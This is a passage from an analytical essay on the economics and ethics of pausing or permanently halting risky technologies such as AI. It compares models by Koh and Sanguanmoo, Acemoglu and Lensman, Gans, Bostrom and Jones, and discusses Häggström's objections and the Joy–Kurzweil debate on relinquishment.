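Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways in which rules fail this test. A firm may stop early or push ahead to get easier terms later. The regulator may learn enough to rule out the kind of firm that a harsh provision was meant for, which leaves the provision without a purpose. Or the technology may have advanced so far that carrying out an earlier threat no longer helps anyone.

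Their second theorem assumes a finite number of possible scales and shows that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that passes the test and also gives the best worst case. Other rules can match its guarantee, such as one that sets the same caps and pays the firm to go right up to them. But the regulator would later want to cancel those payments, because without them a firm with bad news would be more likely to hold back. Once she has removed every such payment, only the caps remain.

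A fixed cut-off usually needs a promise not to change it later. In the illustration, a legislature that caps the technology at one-tenth for ever and then learns that it is good gives up 9 in the second period if it keeps the cap. Firms and patients will press it to change the law, and they will be right under the model's assumptions, which include a regulator who always wants what society wants. People who expect later regulators to give in to lobbying may prefer a rule that is hard to relax, and the theorem does not show that they are wrong. Some people would also still support a cut-off after learning that a technology is safe, such as those who back the 14-day rule because they object to embryo research itself.

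### Time to build protection

The main model leaves out the most common argument for going slowly, which is that people can use the time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo add it later in the paper by letting a bad technology turn into a good one at some rate, for instance because researchers develop a vaccine or a legislature passes a liability law. This rate falls or stays the same as the scale grows, since harm is harder to repair once a technology is widely used. Both theorems still hold, with different caps.

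Suppose that, in the illustration, a bad technology has a one-in-three chance of becoming good by period two if people keep it at one-tenth scale, and no chance at full scale. This raises the value of starting small from 6.5 to 7.7 if people learn the truth, and from 1.1 to 4.1 if they learn nothing, so delay can be worthwhile even without learning. Whether it is depends on how productive the protective work is, which *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats as uncertain.

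### Learning by waiting alone

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to be disastrous. If disaster strikes, some of the industries that have adopted the technology can't switch back. Society learns about the risk only by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, and people learn at the same rate however many industries use the technology.

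In their numerical example, the chance of a disaster is 20 per cent at the start, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. The chance falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and about 3 per cent after 40. The best policy is to begin with the industries where the damage would be smallest and add others as confidence grows, slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology raises growth from 2 to 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it raises growth to 3.8 per cent.

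In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a faster-growing technology should be adopted more slowly if the damage it could do is large. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology's power, so a faster-growing technology does more harm in the industries that cannot abandon it. The other is that waiting forgoes a smaller share of the benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 per cent a year, so benefits that grow at 3.8 per cent lose only about 0.2 per cent of their present value with each year. Most of the total therefore lies far in the future, and a delay now barely reduces it. Where the damage in an industry would be smaller than the output the technology adds, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

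In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every industry eventually adopts the technology, even when the damage is large, unless the disaster happens first. This is an argument for slowing adoption, and a permanent cap would be a mistake in the model. The argument concerns use rather than development, because the technology improves at the same rate however few industries have adopted it. Unregulated companies adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. One remedy Acemoglu and Lensman consider is to let low-risk industries adopt freely and bar the others until a set date, which amounts to a pause for part of the economy.

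Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people can learn about a technology's risks before it is widely used. This assumption is a weakness because people may learn very little from a year without a disaster if hardly anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread, and they acknowledge that early adoption might either teach people more or raise the risk.

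### Learning by use alone

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, makes the opposite assumption and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. If people can discover a harm only by using AI, this is generally a reason to adopt it sooner, so that they find the harm while they can still respond. Economic Policy's summary of the paper, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, gives misinformation, disrupted schooling and lost jobs as examples of harms that are hard to assess without deployment.

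In an earlier draft, Gans (2024) assumes that the chance of detecting a harm equals the share of full scale in use, so a trial at one-tenth scale would expose a bad technology only one time in ten. Under that assumption, starting at one-tenth in the illustration is worth about 1.6, less than the 2 from going to full scale at once. The best first step is about 58 per cent of full scale, worth about 3, and any first step smaller than a sixth is worse than going to full scale at once. The large advantage the table shows for starting small therefore comes from assuming that a small trial is enough to show whether the technology is harmful.

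When adoption cannot be reversed, the chance to learn by using a technology brings optimists and pessimists closer together. Someone who sees a 70 per cent chance that the technology is good would go to full scale immediately if they expected to learn nothing, but holds back if they expect to learn from use. At 65 per cent, full scale loses 0.5 a period on average, so someone who expected to learn nothing would never build, while someone who expects to learn would try the technology at a little under half scale. The argument for speed is much stronger if adoption is fully reversible. Going to full scale at once is then worth 8 in the original illustration, more than any slower start, because people can shut down a bad technology after one period.

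According to Gans, laboratory tests work for medicines and building materials, which behave much the same inside and outside the laboratory, but work badly when people change their behaviour in response to the technology. An early test of AI in schools might find only that pupils lose interest in their essays, but miss new ways of teaching that take years to develop. A test can therefore also hold back something harmless. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, written for a general audience, recommends small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, instead of a pause. That advice fits the original table better than it fits Gans's formula, under which small experiments reveal little.

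Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a formal version of the small start. The regulator first decides whether developers may release a system at once or must test it in a restricted setting, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. Guerreiro et al. reject taxes as a substitute because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one expects. This safety gate depends on the regulator being able to withdraw the system after the test.

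### Can people read the signals?

In the illustration, the regulator learns for certain in period two whether the technology is good or bad. If the regulator instead misread one result in five, sometimes scaling up a bad technology and sometimes holding back a good one, starting small would be worth 4.2 instead of 6.5. That is still better than starting at full scale, but the advantage disappears at an error rate of nearly two in five.

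Delay is a harder problem than error. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study a planner who may trigger a catastrophe by crossing an unknown threshold and sees the result only later. They compare her to a skater on thinning ice, who may have time to turn back after the first crack. They call the chance that past steps have already triggered the catastrophe "the legacy of the past". Suppose that the latest step had a 10 per cent chance of crossing the threshold, and that the catastrophe would then follow at a constant rate, after ten years on average. One year without a catastrophe would lower the legacy only to 9.1 per cent, and twenty such years would lower it to 1.5 per cent. A speed limit that allowed a new step every year would therefore give a regulator far too little time to learn from each step before permitting the next.

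In Liski and Salanié's model, the best response to a high legacy depends on whether cutting back now would make the catastrophe less severe. If it would not, the planner goes further than she otherwise would, to enjoy the benefits while they last. If it would, she may retreat, wait for the legacy to fade, and later return to the old level or beyond it. She finally settles at the same level whatever the legacy was. This supports a pause but not a permanent stop. However, the planner can lower infections or emissions, whereas a society can't forget how to make something, so the result applies better to the number of people using a technology than to the knowledge behind it.

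In their June 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo describe the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments as premature in hindsight. They write that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and that scaling has taught people a great deal. The lessons from scaling are fair evidence for their view. The lack of harm is weaker evidence, for the reason they gave in 2024, and weaker still if the worst harms take years to appear.

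### Small harms and large ones

Koh and Sanguanmoo also assume that a bad technology is bad at every scale, but some technologies are harmless until many people use them. In the 1980s, investment funds bought "portfolio insurance", a method of selling shares automatically as prices fell. It worked well enough for a single fund, so a trial with one fund could not have revealed the danger. In October 1987 many funds tried to sell at the same time, and the presidential commission on the crash counted their selling among its causes.

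Suppose the technology in the illustration yields +1 at one-tenth scale whether it is good or bad, and the harm appears only at full scale. A small start then reveals nothing. Keeping the technology at one-tenth scale permanently is worth 2, the same as going to full scale at once or after one period, but with no risk of losing 20. If the chance that the technology is good is 65 per cent instead of 70, the permanent cap is the best of the three options. A regulator who took the quiet first period as proof of safety would expect to gain 10 by scaling up, when the true average was 1 or less. A fixed cut-off is therefore a reasonable choice when small trials are uninformative, waiting doesn't help either, and a large mistake can't be reversed.

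### Steps that allow no second try

All the models here assume that someone will be left to act on the bad news, which is a poor assumption for the worst dangers. Suppose that a bad technology could cause a catastrophe, with a loss of 1,000, on its first one-tenth step. If the chance of that were more than about 2.2 per cent, starting small would be worth less than never building, even though it would certainly reveal whether the technology was bad. Waiting without building anything then becomes more attractive, provided that people can learn while they wait.

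Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project asked whether the explosion could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. They could not safely find out by trying, so they calculated how fast the reaction would lose energy and concluded that it could not sustain itself. When a step cannot be tried safely, a slower pace reduces the risk only if somebody uses the extra time to do such calculations.

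## How much is lost by a delay

While these calculations are being made, people go without the technology's benefits. How much they lose depends on how long the delay lasts and whose losses count. On a person-affecting view, only effects on people who exist now, or will exist in any case, matter. On an impersonal view, all the value in an outcome matters, including the lives of people who may never exist. The same pause can therefore be justified on one view but not on the other.

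### Lost income

Income is the easiest loss to calculate. The table starts from an income of 1 a year.

| Growth | Income after 50 years | Total income over the 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent a year | 2.69 | 86 |
| None for five years, then 2 per cent | 2.44 | 78 |
| 1 per cent a year | 1.64 | 65 |
| None | 1.00 | 50 |

A five-year halt leaves income about 9 per cent lower in every later year. Halving the growth rate leaves it 39 per cent lower by year 50, and the gap keeps widening. A permanent slowdown therefore reduces income much more than a short halt does, and the same was true of the level of technology.

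These figures apply to a whole economy, and restricting one technology would usually cost less. They also measure money, which matters less to people the more of it they have.

### The impersonal view

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how much is lost by a delay in settling space if potential people count. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If each could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. Bostrom's lowest estimate is that each second of delay loses about 100 trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, the estimate rises to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

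Despite these losses, Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a decade loses a minute fraction of the possible total, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would last more than a billion years and each year counts equally, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The forum post *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* treats Bostrom's essay as the intellectual foundation for judging AI by different standards from other policy questions.

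Bostrom's figure of ten million years depends on civilization having a good chance of lasting that long. Under a constant hazard of 1 per cent a century, its expected future is only 10,000 years, and reducing the risk by a percentage point is worth a delay of about a century. That is a hundred thousand times less than Bostrom's figure, but still longer than most proposed pauses. The conclusion that reducing risk can justify a delay therefore doesn't depend on the ten-million-year figure, provided that the delay does lower the risk. If Trammell and Aschenbrenner are right that slower development usually raises the risk, then from an impersonal view the delay is bad both for the time lost and for the added risk.

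### Does the end move too?

In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Toby Ord asks what humanity gains by reaching every later stage of progress sooner. He pictures history as a curve whose height is the value of each year, so the area under it is the total value of history. Advancing progress by a year moves the rest of the curve one year to the left. If something outside human control fixes the date when humanity ends, humanity gains an extra year at the highest level it ever reaches. If the end also comes a year earlier, humanity gains little or nothing, because the same history just happens sooner.

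Ord's argument also works in reverse, for a delay. Suppose that each year is worth 1 for the next century and 10 after that, and that humanity ends in year 1,000. The total is 9,100. If people delay progress by five years and the end date stays fixed, they get five more years at 1 and five fewer at 10, so the total falls by 45, or about 0.5 per cent. If the end also comes five years later, they keep all the years at 10 and gain five at 1, so the total rises by 5.

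An asteroid is an example of a fixed end. A disaster caused by reaching some new level of technology is an example of a moving one, because a delay postpones it by the same amount. Nobody knows which kind is more likely to end humanity, and Ord concludes that this ignorance undermines the general case for advancing progress. He would rather people worked on influencing which kinds of progress come first, which is the aim of differential technological development. The same ignorance weakens the objection that a pause must deprive future generations of a great deal. In the example, even the worst case is a loss of half a per cent, which cutting extinction risk by half a percentage point would offset.

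### The person-affecting view

Bostrom pointed out in 2003 that speed matters far more to someone who counts only existing people, since those who die during a delay never benefit from the technology. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) works out the consequences for AI. Bostrom was responding to people who want to halt AI development, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. He replies that one could equally say that everyone dies if nobody builds it.

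About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Bostrom expects that a superintelligence sharing human aims could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore compares launching one to risky surgery for a fatal illness, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because the player starts out healthy.

In his simplest model, the choice is between launching now and never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everybody's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means when x is below about 97 per cent.

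The general condition accounts for the quality of life as well as its length. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching immediately is better than never launching if x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

If life afterwards were twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life at the present quality, it would be 33 per cent. Nearly all of the 97 per cent thus comes from the assumed 1,400 years. It also depends on everybody getting them. If only one person in ten received the treatment and the rest lived out their usual 40 years, the average after a successful launch would be 176 years and the threshold 77 per cent.

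### How long to wait

Few people who want to slow AI would limit the choice to launching it now or never. In Bostrom's next model, safety work lowers the risk by a fixed proportion each year, and people can launch at any time. Unlike Binder's rule in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, this model counts ordinary deaths during the wait, which greatly increase the loss from waiting.

If a 20 per cent risk falls by a tenth each year, waiting for a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. That gains 28 years of life per person, which is 2 per cent of 1,400 years. But people in the model have 40 years left on average, so 2.5 per cent of them die during that year, and each loses an 80 per cent chance of 1,400 years. Averaged over everyone, that loss is also 28 years per person. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, and the best wait is eight months.

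If r is the continuous rate at which safety work lowers the risk (0.105 for a fall of 10 per cent a year), people should launch when the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). The table gives the best delay for several starting risks, and its last column shows this launch level.

| Yearly fall in risk | Start at 5% | Start at 20% | Start at 50% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% | Launch at or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
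| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay | 97% |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 31.4 years | 69% |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.0% |

(For a starting risk of 95 per cent and a yearly fall of 1 per cent, the paper prints 14.3 years, but its formula gives 31.4.)

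The longest waits are for high risks that fall slowly. If the risk falls very fast, a year or two is enough, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little. The rule fixes a level of risk, so it works more like a safety gate than a pause of set length. A group that keeps making progress will reach the launch level, even if by then new people have replaced those who died.

#### Discounting and caution

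The model so far treats a year of life in the year 3000 as equal to one next year. With a discount rate of 3 per cent, 1,400 years of life are worth about as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching then drops from 97 to 44 per cent. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year, discounting raises the best delay from nothing to 29 years. Discounting matters much less when safety improves faster, and if the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay rises from 9.4 years to 11.3.

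A better life after the launch, by contrast, shortens the wait, because impatient people want it soon. If life would be twice as good, the wait falls from 11.3 years to 6.7. But Bostrom shows that even if life afterwards were infinitely good, people with this discount rate and 10 per cent yearly progress should still wait whenever the risk was above about 34 per cent, because waiting raises their chance of reaching that life.

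He also allows for people who would not risk their lives on a coin toss to live twice as long. He takes their degree of caution from health economics, and it raises the 6.7 years to 8.4. People would then launch at a risk of about 21 per cent, still far above what most would accept from a medicine or an aircraft.

#### Who dies during the delay

The model's death rate is too high for short delays. A constant 2.5 per cent a year does give an average of 40 more years of life, but it puts too many deaths in the early years, because most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. The 62 million deaths a year that Bostrom cites are only about 0.76 per cent of 8.2 billion people. At that rate, the launch level for a risk that falls by 10 per cent a year is 6 per cent instead of 19. The launch level would rise as the people now alive grew older, but the best wait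 from a starting risk of 50 per cent would still be well over nine years.

The next table shows how much a delay would have to reduce a 20 per cent extinction risk to be justified. The impersonal column assumes a billion-year future in which each year counts equally, and the other columns use Bostrom's 1,400 years without discounting.

| Delay | Impersonal view | Person-affecting, 2.5% die each year | Person-affecting, 0.76% die each year |
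|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.00000008 points | 2.0 points | 0.5 points |
| 5 years | 0.0000004 points | 10.3 points | 2.7 points |
| 10 years | 0.0000008 points | No cut is enough | 5.6 points |

With the corrected death rate, existing people lose just over a quarter as much from a delay. The loss is still millions of times greater than on the impersonal view. If the lower death rate is right, a five-year pause that lowered the risk from 20 to 15 per cent would be worthwhile on both views. A pause that lowered it only to 19 per cent would be worthwhile only on the impersonal view.

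Some people alive today have a stronger interest in speed than others. With 10 per cent yearly progress and a 50 per cent starting risk, the best wait under the formula is about four months for a person with ten years to live and nearly thirteen years for a person with sixty. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor have more to gain and less to lose. The best date moves earlier if a policy gives extra weight to the badly off. He considers the idea that a life is full at about seventy, which would favour the young and a longer delay, but rejects it for a world in which the old could be healthy again.

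### A short pause near the end

Safety work may not progress at a steady rate. Bostrom assumes that it goes moderately well before anyone can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not define precisely. Once a system exists, researchers can study it directly and use its abilities in their work. Progress should then be very fast for a few months and slow down as they solve the easier problems.

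In one of Bostrom's eight scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then, from 50 per cent to 30. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 3.6 months, to 21 per cent, and then by 25 per cent over the next year, to 15. After that it falls by 10 per cent a year again, so another year would only bring it to 14 per cent. The best pause lasts 1.3 years, which covers exactly the two periods of faster progress. Pausing for the same 1.3 years before the system existed would have lowered the risk only from 30 to 26 per cent.

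This is the reasoning behind his advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Following the first half of the advice can raise the risk of extinction. Suppose that AGI is twenty years away, that the risk starts at 50 per cent, and that safety work lowers it by 5 per cent a year until then. On the normal schedule, the best time to launch is about year 21, when the risk is about 10 per cent. If people could build the system immediately, the best plan in the model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at 26 per cent. They would accept 16 more points of extinction risk to have the benefits about twenty years sooner, which would be a terrible trade on the impersonal view.

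The rates of progress in these scenarios are assumptions, not measurements. If studying the real system taught researchers less than Bostrom expects, a late pause would lose its special value. Holding back a finished system may also be dangerous. He thinks systems close to AGI could spread the means to make biological weapons or provoke a war. In the five-year scenario, a starting risk of 95 per cent justifies a pause of 4.5 years, but only 1.3 years if the death rate doubles once the system exists.

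A pause is more useful when people can test the system and act on the results. Bostrom adds imperfect tests to his model, which a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing catastrophe fails one time in five. In the five-year scenario, for people who do not know the starting risk, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the average risk slightly, because people no longer hold back systems that keep passing. In both scenarios, people do better with testing than with the best fixed launch date.

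### How a pause can go wrong

The models assume that somebody can choose the date. Bostrom warns that, in practice, an attempt to pause might lose years of benefits without improving safety. If governments pause too early and the pause seems to achieve nothing, people may refuse to pause later, when it would help more. An exemption for national security could move the work into secret military programmes. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the halt, AI may advance suddenly when it ends. Enforcement might require a control apparatus that a government could use for other purposes, and a temporary halt could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

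He prefers a pause in which the leading developer gives up some of its lead, because it ends on its own when a competitor catches up. But leads are short, a few months when he wrote. A government moratorium can last longer but is more likely to outlive its purpose. An international ban closes more loopholes, but it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent because development could not continue anywhere else. He allows for a limited deal in which two rivals suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres are idle.

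Bostrom puts no probabilities on these failures, so nobody can subtract their expected harm from the benefits in his tables. Many of the failures would do less harm to a short, late pause than to a long, early one. This supports his preference for a short, late pause, but it doesn't show that an early pause would do more harm than good.

### Objections to counting only the living

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticizes both how the paper calculates people's interests and the decision to publish the paper. Bostrom's earlier work helped to make the far future a serious moral concern, but here he leaves the far future to a later study that may never appear. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom recommend haste and then disown the recommendation as only the result of a calculation. He adds that most people's preferences are nothing like those assumed in the model. Most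 people would probably not accept a 95 per cent chance of everyone dying in 2030, or even a 1 per cent chance, in exchange for a life of a thousand years.

Readers made similar points in comments on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. One complained that the surgeon never asks the patient, who may want the world not to end, or want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom answered that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He regards it as one of several ethical theories that each have some say in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to find out what each would support. He added that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but can still use an analysis of the odds.

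The reply is a reasonable defence of the research but a weaker one of the presentation, because a slogan about harbours will reach more people than a note about moral parliaments. Bostrom does write that his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. This isn't quite right, because if failure kills everyone, the gamble is not worth taking under the simple model when the chance of success is below about 3 per cent, and no earlier generation had even that. But under the same model, a medieval king with a 5 per cent chance should have risked humanity. The objection is sound in that case, because the model gives no weight to the people who would have come after him.

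Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk could stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. This raises a similar problem, because the simple model then rates a 90 per cent chance of extinction and the certain death of 90 per cent of people as equally good, if the survivors get 1,400 years in both cases. Most people would think both appalling but the first much worse, because humanity would probably have no future. Anyone who shares that judgement gives some weight to people who do not yet exist.

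Giving a little weight to later generations can lengthen the best delay considerably. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the model's best delay is 9.4 years, which gives an average life expectancy of about 910 years and an extinction risk of 19 per cent. Waiting 20 years lowers life expectancy to about 813 years and the risk to 6 per cent. People who would give up a ninth of their expected years for the sake of later generations should therefore wait about twice as long.

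Caring about family doesn't settle the matter. Bostrom argues that the wishes of grandparents who want more time for their grandchildren and those of children who want a cure for their parents roughly cancel out. Häggström points out that this counts only family members who are already alive.

Häggström also suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. A delay affects people without their consent too, including those who die waiting for a cure, but it differs from building superintelligence because the survivors can choose again afterward.

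### Choosing when to stop

Bostrom's models are mainly about length of life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept to become richer. In his basic model, AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society chooses how many years to use it and then switches it off, keeping the income it has reached.

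Let v be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones starts with v at about 6 and assumes that each further year of AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of human extinction. The gain in consumption outweighs the expected loss of life while v is below 10, so people should continue until v reaches 10 and then stop. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

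| How extra consumption loses value | Years of use | Income at the end | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doubling of income halves the value of an extra dollar (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55 times the start | 33% |
| A doubling of income cuts it to a quarter | 4.5 | 1.6 times the start | 4.4% |

In the first case v rises by 0.1 a year and takes forty years to go from 6 to 10, compared with four and a half years in the second. So the chance of extinction people should accept, one in three or one in twenty-three, depends on a moderate disagreement about the value of money. Economists have evidence for both assumptions, though mostly from choices with far smaller stakes.

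The best rule in Jones's model is to stop at a fixed point, defined more by a level of income than by a date. If people halved the pace of technology and the yearly risk also halved, they would take twice as long to reach the same stopping point, with the same total risk. The model leaves out state risk, and including it could weaken the case for stopping.

When Jones assumes that AI also lowers ordinary death rates, people should tolerate a much higher total risk, as Bostrom notes in his summary. Extra consumption is worth less and less to someone who is already rich, but extra years of life lose much less of their value. The person-affecting case for speed therefore depends far more on medicine than on growth.

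### Halting only the frontier

These estimates assume that a delay postpones all the benefits. If Semafor's columnist was right that present AI systems could support years of growth, halting only the development of more advanced systems would sacrifice much less.

Earlier technologies partly support the columnist's claim. Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories, although they had been on sale for well over a decade. By 1929 they supplied more than three-quarters. Much of the gain came after owners rebuilt their factories to give each machine its own motor, instead of driving them all from one central shaft. If the design of new motors had stopped in 1900, owners would still have had plenty of work to do in adopting the existing ones.

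A simple model shows how much smaller the loss would be if a halt applied only at the frontier. Suppose that every new method reaches the average firm exactly twenty years after its invention, and that growth comes only from adopting new methods. If inventors stop for five years, the firm grows as before for twenty years by adopting older inventions, then has five years without growth. From year 25 onwards, income is 9 per cent lower than it would have been. This is the same gap as in the table of incomes, but it comes twenty years later, which makes the loss about 45 per cent smaller in today's terms at a discount rate of 3 per cent.

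The claim is therefore right about the next few years but only partly right about the total loss. People who will be alive and working for the next two decades lose little. Their children lose nearly as much as they would from a halt in everything, unless faster progress afterwards makes up the lost time. Catching up this way would reduce the loss, but it is also the sudden advance that makes an overhang dangerous.

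Not all firms wait twenty years to adopt a new technology, and a halt would immediately affect the quickest adopters and their customers. But existing technology might spread faster during a halt, because companies would have less reason to put off buying it if they expected nothing better the next year. However, inventions usually become cheaper and more reliable through many small improvements as they spread, so a rule that treated those improvements as frontier work would slow the spread too. To limit the loss, a government would have to let developers refine and sell what they already have, and define the difference between a refinement and an advance.

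The claim is weakest on ageing, where the person-affecting argument is strongest. If only superintelligence could reverse ageing, spreading today's systems would not replace it. Bostrom doubts that even systems close to AGI would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments have to pass long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But if doctors found an effective treatment for ageing without superintelligence, people would lose much less by waiting. In Bostrom's five-year scenario with a 50 per cent starting risk, the best pause rises from 1.3 to 6.1 years if the death rate falls to its low level before the launch. Research on ageing that does not depend on frontier AI would make a longer pause easier to justify to the people who would live through it.

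## Stopping for good at a chosen level of technology

Society loses relatively little from a halt of five or ten years because the work eventually resumes. Some people think certain kinds of work should never resume, or never begin.

### Joy's relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for stopping at a chosen level of technology in a *Wired* essay, *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He worried about genetics, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms) and robotics. To make a nuclear weapon, a government has to mine and refine uranium or plutonium. But the newer technologies depend mostly on knowledge, which anyone can copy, and companies develop them for profit. Some of the things made with these technologies might also copy themselves, so one release could keep spreading.

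Joy considered moving people off Earth, but most people would be left behind, and the survivors might take their problems with them. He also considered shields, such as the nanotechnological immune system that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, but he feared that it would attack the biosphere itself. The remaining option was relinquishment, by which he meant giving up the pursuit of dangerous knowledge as well as dangerous technologies. He set no date or condition for resuming, so he was asking for a fixed cut-off, though only in some fields.

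Joy's precedent for giving up a technology was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Joy explains the decision convincingly: such weapons take enormous effort to invent but are easy to copy, so the United States would have been arming its enemies. The treaty is a less encouraging example, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge weapons programme. In 1979, anthrax from one of the programme's military laboratories killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk.

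The inventor Ray Kurzweil had helped to alarm Joy, and he agreed that the dangers were real. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) asked at what level people should relinquish technology. He thought giving up all of it was neither desirable nor feasible, and he also rejected giving up whole fields. He argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because many industries are making things smaller for their own reasons. A ban on a whole field would stop cancer treatments as well as dangerous pathogens, and it would drive the work underground, where terrorists might be the only people left with the expertise.

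Kurzweil did support "fine-grained" relinquishment of narrow applications. One example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, under which nanotechnologists would not build anything that could copy itself in a natural environment. He also suggested banning replicators that carry their own instructions. Replicators would have to get their instructions from a secure central server, which could withhold them.

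Fine-grained relinquishment gives up far less than banning whole fields, but it is harder to check. Joy wrote that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell apart from legitimate work. An inspector enforcing a ban on a whole field only has to find a laboratory, but one enforcing a ban on self-copying machines has to work out what the laboratory's machines can do. Joy and Kurzweil also disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Joy wanted to limit "certain kinds of knowledge", which Kurzweil read as halting entire fields, partly because Joy never said where the line should be.

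Kurzweil found some reassurance in how people have dealt with computer viruses. Their defences have kept the harm from viruses below a thousandth of the good that computers do. He expected a much stronger response to anything that could kill on a large scale. But programmers improved their defences over thousands of attacks, and a strong response comes too late if the first attack kills everyone.

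*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* was harsher, objecting that governments had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, although these are relatively easy to detect, and that coercive enforcement would turn a utopian fantasy into a dystopia. Governments have limited the spread of nuclear weapons better than this objection implies. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, and today nine do.

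MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) called it arrogant to suppose that human logic can anticipate the effects of what people do. This is an odd reason for going ahead, because people who forecast poorly may underestimate a danger as easily as they overestimate it. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing.

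### Accepting the human condition of 2010

In January 2024 a member of the Effective Altruism Forum who signs as H.F. asked why people could not simply accept the human condition as it existed in 2010. The question described a world on these terms:

- Humans remain the dominant intelligent species on Earth's land for more than about 10,000 years.
- Nobody develops AGI, or governments ban or limit it, and AI never has much social or economic impact.
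- Narrow AI, which does particular tasks, never gets much beyond its level in early 2024, or governments ban or limit it.
- Mind uploading, life extension beyond modest medical gains, and other transhumanist projects (attempts to alter human nature through technology) are impossible, or nobody pursues them.
- Nobody discovers aliens or any other intelligence greater than ours.
- Everyone ages and dies within about 100 years of birth.

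Some of these terms, such as the one about aliens, depend more on luck than on policy. The terms also allow much of technology to keep advancing, including solar panels, vaccines and rockets. H.F. proposed a cut-off for technologies that might replace or transform human beings, so the proposal is a broad case of selective relinquishment.

H.F. set feasibility aside and argued that the best way to stop a hostile AI is never to invent one. In H.F.'s view, people had lived tolerably without these technologies and did not need to gamble on them. In the discussion, H.F. also preferred the certain collapse of civilization without AGI to a more than 5 per cent risk of extinction with it, because people have recovered from collapses before.

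The case for a permanent stop needs four premises:

1. Present life is good enough.
2. Further technology carries a large risk of extinction.
3. A stopped world can last.
4. Somebody can enforce the stop.

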